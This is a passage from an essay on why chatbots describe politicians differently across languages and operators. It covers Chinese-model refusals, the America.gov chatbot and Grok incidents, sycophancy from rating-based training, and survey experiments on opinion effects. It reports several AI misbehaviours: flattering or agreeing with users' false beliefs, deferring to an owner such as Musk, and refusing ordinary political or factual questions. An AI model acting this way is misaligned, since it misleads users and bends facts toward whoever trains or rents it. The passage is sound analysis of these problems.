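The last of the six studies covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of a language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often answers in its language favoured its government more than answers in English did. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little or the local-language ones were slightly more critical. The result held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, and when they repeated the test with GPT-5.5.

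This part of the evidence is correlational, and countries without a free press also differ in many other ways. But the Chinese studies make the researchers' explanation plausible. The researchers found no sign that governments had deliberately targeted language models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) has since identified state media in pretraining text across 114 languages.

None of this research covers local politicians. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal and repeats the same phrases, in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. These conditions fit a provincial governor in Turkmenistan fairly well. They may also apply, to a lesser degree, to a mayor in a free country whose town hall publishes most of what is written about him in a minority language.

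### The same claim in Mandarin and English

*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots that also search the web. Analysts put ten false pro-China claims to the chatbots in Mandarin and English, five targeting Taiwan and five targeting the West. In response to ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the false claim 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English.

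One of the claims was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. The French company Mistral's chatbot said in English that there was "no credible, widely reported evidence" of this, but in Mandarin it answered yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. The Mandarin answers cited Chinese-language pages of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while the English answers never cited Sputnik. Stock phrases of Chinese propaganda, such as that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, appeared in 18 percent of the Mandarin answers and 7 percent of the English ones.

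The gap between the languages is less certain than it looks, because the 220 answers behind each percentage concern only ten claims, and a different ten could have given a different gap. The figures for individual chatbots are even less certain. Meta AI's rise from 10 percent in English to 25 percent in Mandarin amounts to three more answers out of 20. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot did worse in English.

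The subject mattered at least as much as the language. The chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan 38 percent of the time in Mandarin and 33 percent in English, compared with 25 and 15 percent for claims about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media cover little of Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill a data void. If so, asking about a Taiwanese politician in English offers less protection against false claims than one might expect.

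### Silence, omission and falsehood in Chinese models

When a model from China gives a poor answer about a political figure, the cause may be its training text or a decision by its developer. Pan and Xu (2026) tried to distinguish between these causes in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 requests about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in Chinese and usually also in English, and aimed for 100 separate conversations per request. Many requests were as simple as "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu."

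Refusals differed most. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the requests, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent.

Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to include the facts that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan often did not answer, but when it did, it was seldom completely inaccurate.

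The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some left out the essential point, as when a description of Chinese internet policy did not mention censorship. Others disputed the premise of the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was one. The rest were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

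That last answer may not be deliberate censorship. If censors have removed nearly everything about Liu from the Chinese web, a model trained on that web may have as little information about him as about an obscure mayor, and its answer may be a guess. The refusals are harder to explain this way. Each model refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. If Chinese text were the main cause, American models should also have refused often when asked in Chinese.

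The study cannot prove what the developers intended, and its newest models date from early 2025. Refusals also don't show how a model describes the people it does discuss. Pan and Xu report in their supporting material that Chinese models refused most often on democratic movements and seldom on Chinese leaders, but a model that always answers questions about Xi may still give a flattering answer every time.

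A newer comparison also shows why one should count refusals separately. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. According to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026), the Chinese chatbots declined to answer 24 percent of the time and the Western ones 0.5 percent. If NewsGuard counted every refusal as a failure, the Chinese chatbots repeated a false claim or let it stand in about 29 percent of answers and the Western ones in about 24 percent, so refusals account for most of the gap.

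Softer distortion depends more on the language. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. They followed the Chinese state's framing 16 percent of the time in Chinese and 6 percent in English, while refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese. Every model followed this framing more often in Chinese, wherever its developer was based. This fits the idea that the training text largely determines a model's wording, while the developer largely determines its refusals.

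Two tests of DeepSeek found opposite differences between English and Chinese. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, the model's bias towards Beijing's position was 40 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese. The paper suggests, as speculation, that someone may have tuned the English answers for foreign readers. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) classed 1 of the model's 1,200 English answers as propaganda, compared with 29 of those in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. The two tests asked different questions, so both results could be right.

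American models also treat leaders differently depending on the country. Osmonbekov (2026), in the business magazine *Fortune*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. Working from Australia, its researchers asked ten models, including one from China, to write political criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent about freer countries. When asked five times for a protest flyer about each leader, Claude Sonnet 4 always refused for Xi and Thailand's king but always complied for Donald Trump and King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro often cited Thai or Cambodian laws against insulting the monarch, which do not bind a user in Australia. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused nothing, so such refusals are avoidable.

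A model that refuses to write a protest flyer may still fully answer the question "Who is the king of Thailand?"

### Croatian Wikipedia

In a small language, a handful of volunteers can control a website's content much as a state controls its media. From 2011 to 2020, a group of administrators had de facto control of Croatian Wikipedia and used it to soften accounts of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War and murdered Serbs, Jews and Roma on a huge scale. An investigation for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found "overt historical revisionism" and concluded that the group seemed to be real-life friends and political allies, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

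The site was easy to take over because so few people edited it. In 2014, fewer than two dozen editors made more than 100 edits a month. Volunteers eventually removed the group. But according to The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the investigator considered the recovery incomplete and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

Nobody seems to have shown that this affected a chatbot, but it could have, because Wikipedia is a standard part of training text and one of the sources chatbots cite most. A language with few speakers also has few other reference works to outweigh it. Training collections contain old copies of web pages too, so a model may learn from the uncorrected version of a biography that editors fixed years ago.

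The effect could also be small. Croatian is so close to Serbian and Bosnian that a model can probably learn from text in all three, and much of that text condemns the Ustaše. Models also learn a great deal about the subject from English text. A researcher could test this by continuing to train two copies of a small model, one on Croatian Wikipedia as it stood in 2019 and one on the corrected version, and then asking both about the same wartime politicians. Researchers could also ask current chatbots the same questions in Croatian, Serbian and English, several times each.

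An obscure local official of the Ustaše period would be a better test than the Ustaše leader. Historians in many countries have written about the leader, but the captured article may have been the only text online about the official.

### Legitimate national perspectives

Some differences between languages need no correction. A Hungarian who asks about Michael the Brave may want to know what his rule meant for the Hungarians of Transylvania, while a Romanian may care more about the union of 1600. Good encyclopedias in the two countries would also give these subjects different amounts of space. English is not a neutral standard either, so the shifts between languages that Buyl and colleagues found do not by themselves show in which language the answers are fairer.

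This defence covers emphasis and judgment, but not facts. Whether millions of people signed a petition against Lai is a question of fact, and the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist is false in every language. The defence also does not excuse leaving out a fact that both sides accept, such as Michael's conquest of Transylvania.

The defence also assumes that people in the country were free to disagree. Romanian historians can publish the view that Michael had no national goal, so if most Romanian text still says he had one, that is some evidence of Romanian opinion. A Chinese journalist cannot safely publish an equally critical view of Xi, so Chinese text about him shows what the government permits. Many Chinese people may privately disagree with it, so it would be wrong to call its slant a national perspective.

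A user's language is also a poor guide to their nationality. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, training on mainland state news had its largest spillover on answers in Traditional Chinese. A voter in Taipei who asks about a Taiwanese candidate could therefore get an answer influenced by the Chinese government, which wants to annex Taiwan. Similarly, someone in Kyiv who asks a question in Russian is not asking for the Russian government's view.

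A chatbot can respect real differences by describing them. It could tell readers in both languages that Romanian accounts tend to present Michael as a unifier and Hungarian ones as an invader. It could also report that the two communities' newspapers in X's border town judged the trial differently, as long as both answers mention the conviction.

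## Instructions and training choices made by companies and governments

Decisions people make after pretraining partly determine whether a chatbot tells readers that Romanians and Hungarians remember Michael the Brave differently. Suppose the council of Mayor X's town rents a model and offers residents a chatbot about local history. If the council adds the line "Speak respectfully of former mayors" to the system prompt, the chatbot might start calling X's conviction "a legal dispute" the same day. Anyone who saw the prompt could guess the cause, and the council could delete the line in a minute.

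Fine-tuning leaves no such line to find. If the people who rate a developer's draft answers tend to prefer warm descriptions of people, training makes the model describe everyone a little more warmly. The effect carries over to products that other operators build on the model, and the council may never learn of it.

A chatbot's refusal rules can come from its system prompt, its fine-tuning or a filter, which is a separate program that checks questions or answers before the user sees a reply. A rule that looks neutral can still favour some people. If a council's chatbot refuses to discuss criminal cases, the rule helps only former mayors with a conviction. Chinese models, which often refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics, are the clearest large-scale example of refusal rules.

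Operators can also choose which websites a chatbot searches, and even the model's supplier may not know which ones they chose. Perplexity supplies the technology for the chatbot on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. In Newstalk ZB's *Too woke for them*, Perplexity spokesman Dwyer says Truth Social has probably selected the sources, but Perplexity cannot see what customers do with its service. The chatbot still challenged some of Trump's claims.

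### America.gov

On September 29, 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website whose chatbot answers questions about the federal government from official sources. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the site, and the chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models.

The America.gov chatbot immediately contradicted President Trump. It gave the certified result of the 2020 election as 306 electoral votes for Joe Biden and 232 for Trump, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). When Associated Press reporters asked about a third term, it replied that the Constitution allows nobody to be elected president more than twice (Weissert, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, 2026). The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that the chatbot's early answers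 generally relied on evidence and government records, even when these contradicted Trump.

CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale asked the White House about the answers. An unnamed official replied that the site would "continue to be updated" with the most accurate federal information, and that the administration had "been clear" about the 2020 election, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). By then the chatbot had begun to refuse some questions. Read in chronological order, the reports by Weissert, Legum (*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, 2026), and Lotz (*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, 2026) show that the refusals were intermittent.

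| Time | What reporters found |
|---|---|
| September 29, morning | Answers on the 2020 election, grocery prices and other subjects |
| During Trump's launch speech | Refusals on the 2020 election, his impeachments and his felony convictions |
| Afternoon | A refusal on grocery prices |
| Evening | Answers to such questions again |
| September 30, morning | Refusals for some users, answers for others |
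| September 30, later | Answers again for a reporter who had received refusals that morning |

On the morning of September 30, Lotz asked the chatbot who had won in 2020, and it replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results." When a colleague in Arkansas asked, it answered that Biden had won. Reporters also got different responses about inflation that day. The chatbot told Agence France-Presse that Trump was wrong to call inflation under Biden the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), but Dale reported that it refused to answer a question on the same subject.

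A week later an arts reporter asked the chatbot about 40 questions. Schrader (2026), in *Trump’s A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies’ words*, reports that it rejected three false premises he had planted and correctly described the budget history of the National Endowment for the Arts. But when he asked whether Trump had ever been sued over art, it called Trump "a private individual" and declined to answer. A rule meant to protect the privacy of ordinary citizens may have caused this refusal, even though Trump is the sitting president and his lawsuits are public record.

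Schrader also found that the chatbot left out part of an order Trump had issued in July about the Smithsonian Institution. The order declared that the institution's leaders could not be trusted to give an honest account of the country's history. The chatbot didn't mention this and mostly described the order's instructions for sidewalk signs on Park Service land.

### What could explain the refusals

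The White House has not explained what changed, and the GSA did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's rules. Fortune's headline on Weissert's article says the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the article reports only that the answers changed. Dale wrote more cautiously that the administration "appears" to have changed the chatbot.

The wording of the refusals suggests that the chatbot had some rule against political commentary. It is less clear whether someone added the rule during the launch or it was there from the start. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a factual question about a political dispute may be close to what a model treats as too political. Whether the model answers could then depend on chance. Gemini and Grok may also apply the same rule differently, and the site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours.

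Stored answers could explain why some users kept getting an old reply after a change, but not why a new kind of reply appeared. Chance and the use of two models could explain why colleagues got different answers on the same morning. They are a weaker explanation for why the Associated Press first got answers and then refusals on several subjects during a single speech. But reporters also choose what to publish. They had little reason to mention a refusal on the first morning, when the news was that the chatbot contradicted Trump, and more reason later, when the refusals had become news.

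Someone probably changed the instructions or a filter at least once, but this is an inference. If so, the motive could have been to protect Trump or to keep a service meant for passports and benefits out of politics. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI systems, told Lotz that the cause could be chance or an effort to align the answers with what the president wants. One way to test for favouritism would be to ask equally often about the impeachments of Trump and Bill Clinton, because a general rule against political questions should block both.

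Another change in the chatbot's wording has a much clearer cause. On launch day Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". When Schrader asked about the arts endowment's funding priorities, the chatbot used the new term, although the endowment's page had the old one. It gave the original wording when he asked for an exact quotation, and cited the order as the reason for its own wording. A chatbot's account of its instructions can be invented, but this order is public and the answers match it. A government can therefore change how its chatbot paraphrases a source without changing the source.

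### Grok and Elon Musk

xAI's Grok has the best-documented series of such incidents, because users found some of its instructions and the company later published others. In February 2025, users saw that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They had asked who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without approval. He added that Musk had not been involved and that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

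Outsiders could not check who wrote the line, but if Babuschkin's account is accurate, one employee changed what Grok told users about two of the most powerful people in the country. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, promised stricter review and started publishing its prompts.

In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with a post that seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods, it named Hitler. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to an update that had been live for 16 hours. It said the update brought back old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, and that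 Grok then copied extremist views from users' posts. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

xAI stressed that the fault was separate from the underlying model. This is plausible as an account of what set off the posts, since they stopped after the company removed the instructions. But an instruction to match a user's tone does not mention Hitler, and a model with firmer training might have refused to go along. A few days earlier, the company had also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

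That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a question about a political dispute. Willison reproduced this and found no instruction for it in the prompt. xAI explained that when someone asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to prevent this. A chatbot may therefore defer to its owner without being instructed to, just because it learned in training who the owner is.

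In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James and ranked Musk's mind among the greatest in history. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick the model, had manipulated Grok into praising him. Some users surely did try to provoke absurd answers, but that does not explain well why Grok also praised Musk in reply to fairly plain comparisons. The name-swapping method would be a good test. If the same questions produced equally absurd praise of another businessman, the questions probably caused it. If they produced such praise only for Musk, the likelier causes would be Grok's training, its instructions or the posts it retrieved.

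These incidents concern answers about well-known people, where thousands of users could spot something odd. If an instruction had favoured a small-town mayor instead of Musk, probably nobody would have noticed. Some incidents also concern plain historical facts. An Associated Press item on PBS reports that French authorities decided to investigate Grok after it questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, notes that the US government has kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million people. Her organisation belonged to a coalition that complained to the government that Grok is not neutral.

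### How training for approval produces agreement

Musk's description of Grok as too eager to please applies to chatbots in general. Researchers call the tendency to agree with the user "sycophancy", and fine-tuning on people's ratings can cause it. In one common method, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

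Suppose a user writes, "I've always admired Mayor X. Tell me about him." One draft praises him and leaves out the trial, while the other mentions it. The chatbot initially produces both equally often, and raters choose the flattering draft 60 percent of the time. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the best solution is

new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β is a setting that limits how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The chatbot would then give the flattering answer about 98 percent of the time. Real training does not reach this solution exactly, and developers can add other goals such as accuracy. But the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can become a nearly fixed habit in the model.

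Raters seem to prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed which features of an answer made people choose it and found that agreement with the user's views was among the strongest. Users' ratings can have the same effect after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery.

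Training a chatbot to sound friendlier can be enough to make its answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, of the University of Oxford, tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on answers rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions with clear answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

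The researchers reported that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, so a model that had been wrong 20 percent of the time would now be wrong 30 to 50 percent of the time. On ordinary questions, the average rise was about 7 points, from original error rates of 4 to 35 percent. The rise was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

The warm models were also about 40 percent more likely to support a user's false belief. This is a relative increase, such as a rise from 25 to 35 percent. One of the beliefs was that Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. An original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. Its warm version replied that many people believed he had escaped and suggested that declassified American documents supported the idea.

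Training a model on new answers can damage it, whatever their tone. To check for this, the researchers also trained some of the models to sound cold. These stayed about as accurate as the originals, which is good evidence that warmth caused most of the errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

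The study did not include requests for biographies, and companies that build warm chatbots may train them differently. Still, it suggests a risk for people who already admire a politician. If an admirer wrongly believes that Mayor X resigned because of his health and asks, "Mayor X resigned because of his health, didn't he?", a warm chatbot may be more likely to confirm it. A critic who asks whether X stole from the swimming pool fund may also get a false confirmation, and both would come away more convinced of what they already thought.

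An audit that asks only "Who was X?" would not detect whether a chatbot selects facts to suit the user's opinion of X. To measure this, researchers would have to ask the question neutrally, as an admirer and as a critic, then compare which facts appear in each answer. They should also test with memory switched on, because a chatbot that has stored a user's earlier praise of X may slant its answer even when the question is neutral.

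### Missouri's demand over a ranking of presidents

Politicians have also tried to influence how chatbots describe them and their allies. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a request for chatbots to rank the last five presidents "specifically regarding antisemitism." His office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Trump last. The office gave no ranking by Microsoft's Copilot, but Bailey wrote to Microsoft anyway.

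Bailey argued that the companies advertise their chatbots as neutral, so any deliberate distortion would deceive customers and might break Missouri's consumer protection law. He demanded that they explain whether they train their systems to treat political views differently and hand over all internal records on how they select or censor inputs. As evidence that the ranking was wrong, he pointed out that Trump had moved the American embassy to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states.

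Bailey is right that a company would mislead customers if it secretly told its chatbot to rank Trump last while advertising neutrality. February's instruction to Grok, which worked in Trump's favour, shows that such things can happen. But a low ranking is weak evidence of a secret instruction. According to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*, when the Jewish Telegraphic Agency repeated the question, ChatGPT cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock", and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal. Jewish groups had criticised Trump for incidents of this kind. Bailey's list is mostly about policy towards Israel, while ChatGPT's is about Trump's words and associations. A president's ranking therefore depends on which of these one counts, a choice that facts can't settle.

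Critics regarded the letters as censorship. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the legal scholar Genevieve Lakier said that an attorney general may enforce consumer law but may not use it as a threat to make a company change its product's statements about the president. She relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling in favor of the National Rifle Association, which had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to cut ties with it over its political views. Reason, a libertarian magazine, suggested that Bailey had chosen the language of false advertising because he knew he could not order companies to praise Trump. It also noted that he gave no examples of the "radical rhetoric" he said Gemini had produced about the founding fathers.

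Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, also points out that Bailey was inconsistent. Bailey had helped lead a lawsuit accusing the federal government of pressuring social networks to remove posts, and he sent no letter to xAI, although Grok had called itself MechaHitler that same week.

The letters may influence companies even if they would fail in court. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that companies often have political reasons to appease officials rather than resist them. If a company softened its chatbot's answers about Trump to avoid an investigation, that would also be a form of bias. A chatbot could avoid the problem by declining to rank the presidents and describing what each did and said, using the same kinds of facts for all five.

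### The executive order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). One of its examples of bias is a model that changed "the race or sex of historical figures", including popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, when users requested images. The order attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the passage to images made by Google's Gemini and a Meta tool in 2024. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

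Although this example concerns pictures rather than written biographies, an image of a Black Founding Father is as false as a sentence that gives him the wrong birthplace. The example also shows that a choice meant to make a product fairer can distort history.

The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into answers unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. A company that loses a contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for the removal of its model.

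The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public, but if a developer trains one model for everybody, changes made to satisfy the government would also reach ordinary users. A developer could avoid this by giving the government version a separate system prompt.

Supporters can reasonably argue that many people now get information from AI, that taxpayers should not pay for a biased product, and that several of the tests described earlier found that popular models lean left. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty would help with questions about Mayor X, about whom a chatbot usually has little reliable information.

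Critics doubt that the government will apply the principles evenly. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and Gizmodo's *Can MechaHitler Pass Trump's Anti-Woke AI Test* connects this to the administration's wider campaign against such programmes. An official who defines bias by one side's ideas may not recognise bias from the other side. The Office of Management and Budget's later guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but drops that example from the second.

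The guidance gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. They must request basic documents from sellers, such as a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. If an agency thinks it needs more, it can request system prompts, descriptions of content filters and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable.

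Hickok calls the principles a good starting point but considers the enforcement weak, because companies can grade their own models, complaints usually go to the seller, and most leading developers already had contracts. She also argues that a language model cannot determine what is true. That claim is too strong for a chatbot that retrieves good sources. For example, on its first morning, America.gov used official records to correct the president who had signed the order.

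In early 2026 the GSA proposed stricter contract terms that would let the government test a model for bias at any time without disclosing its methods, and end the contract if the model failed, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency then delayed the plan to allow more time for comments. Secret tests are useful because a developer cannot train a model to pass them. But if nobody outside the government can see the questions, an administration could also fail a model for accurate criticism of the president.

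### Publishing the instructions

The order lets companies meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their system prompts and other documents. This is sensible, because people who disagree about whether an instruction is fair can still benefit from seeing it. But under the guidance, a company discloses its prompt to the agency that buys the model, and the agency does not have to publish it. It is also unclear whether the principles cover instructions that an agency writes for a model it has bought.

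When Lotz asked the America.gov chatbot about its rules, it replied that it could not share its internal instructions. If the GSA kept a public, dated archive of the site's prompts and filter rules, anyone could check whether staff had added a rule against political questions during Trump's speech. The archive would also help the White House if the refusals were due only to chance.

However, a published prompt can be incomplete. Some of the instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts were in code that ran before the model, so readers of its published prompts could not have known they were active. Readers also cannot learn from a prompt how the model was fine-tuned. Even if the council in Mayor X's town published its whole prompt, and the prompt did not ask for respect towards former mayors, its chatbot might still leave out the trial because raters who had never heard of X preferred kinder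 descriptions.

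## What slanted accounts do to readers' opinions

An account of Mayor X that leaves out his trial does more harm if it improves readers' opinion of him. Researchers have looked for such effects in survey experiments, which randomly assign people to different texts or chatbots and compare their opinions afterward. Most of these experiments concern historical events, policies or national candidates.

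### Accurate summaries of two historical events

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI-written summary can change political opinions even when its facts are right. Their 1,912 participants resembled the US population in several respects. Each read about two events: the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, when student groups demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

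Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read a default version by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two groups, the researchers gave GPT-4o liberal or conservative opinions based on survey data and had it write from that perspective. All the AI versions kept to the facts and differed in framing, tone and emphasis.

Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them over the two events.

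| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference in average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. With a *d* of 0.14, a random reader of the default summaries would have a more liberal score than a random Wikipedia reader about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. For the liberal summaries, the figure is about 58 percent. All three effects were small but statistically significant. The default summaries had about half the effect of the liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a slant.

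The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points further to the right. A tendency to resist opposing views would not explain why conservatives accepted the liberal version. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leaning.

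The default result matters most for ordinary users, but it is also the least certain. It was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. Real effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical check gave moderate evidence of no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample. Someone should repeat the experiment, preferably with a newer model and more than two events.

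The experiment shows that two accurate texts can lead readers to different opinions. Wikipedia may have a slant of its own, so the experiment doesn't establish which text is fairer.

### From events to people

The researchers deliberately chose events that few people know about. Karell said that accounts of well-known events, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have had no effect because many people already have firm views on them (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). If he is right, an account of a little-known local figure should influence readers more than an account of a famous president.

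The effect on opinions of a person could also be larger than the effects in the table. A resident's opinion of a former mayor may depend entirely on what the account says, whereas a reader can learn about a strike in 1919 without changing their mind about strikes in general. Leaving out a criminal conviction is also a bigger change than altering the tone. But readers may care so little about a former mayor that they forget the account within a day. Shu and colleagues asked for opinions right after reading, so their results don't show how long any effect lasts.

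An experiment on omission would need to compare the effects of different accounts, as this one did, and not just opinions before and after reading. Suppose a resident who has never heard of X rates him 50 out of 100. She would rate him 65 after reading about the ring road and the pool, and 35 after reading an account that also mentions the conviction. Comparing her ratings before and after the first account shows a shift of 15 points, but leaving out the conviction makes a difference of 30. Most people would want to know about the conviction before judging him, so the fall to 35 is not a sign of manipulation.

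### Chatbots compared with internet search

Chatbots look better in experiments that measure knowledge. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the main trial, 1,147 people in Britain each researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and the others used a search engine. Before and after their research, they rated how much they agreed with eight true and eight false statements on a scale of 1 to 7. The topics they had not researched served as a comparison.

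In the chatbot group, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. In the search group, the changes were 0.08 and 0.10. There was almost no difference between chatbots and search in a statistical model that also accounted for the other topics.

The title's "as effectively" is a little stronger than the data allow. The researchers decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in their model as negligible. Their estimate was 0.02, but plausible values ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The overall benefit from research was 0.26, so chatbots could be up to about a third less effective than search, or considerably more effective. The trial still makes it unlikely that using a chatbot left people less informed than before.

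In separate trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen view or to support whatever the user already believed. Surprisingly, participants' beliefs in the true and false statements changed about as much as they did with the ordinary version.

After researching the topics, participants agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. The shift was about the same whether they used search engines or chatbots. The facts they found may have supported progressive views on these topics, or the sources may have leaned progressive, and the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

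On the topics tested, a chatbot seems to be a reasonable substitute for a search engine and slightly faster, with participants needing 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search. But thousands of independent pages discuss immigration and climate change. The UK AI Security Institute itself points out that a chatbot gives a single fluent answer, while a search engine lists several sources. For X, that single answer may come from his foundation. The trial also did not cover models known for a strong political bias or the newest chatbots, most of which can search the web.

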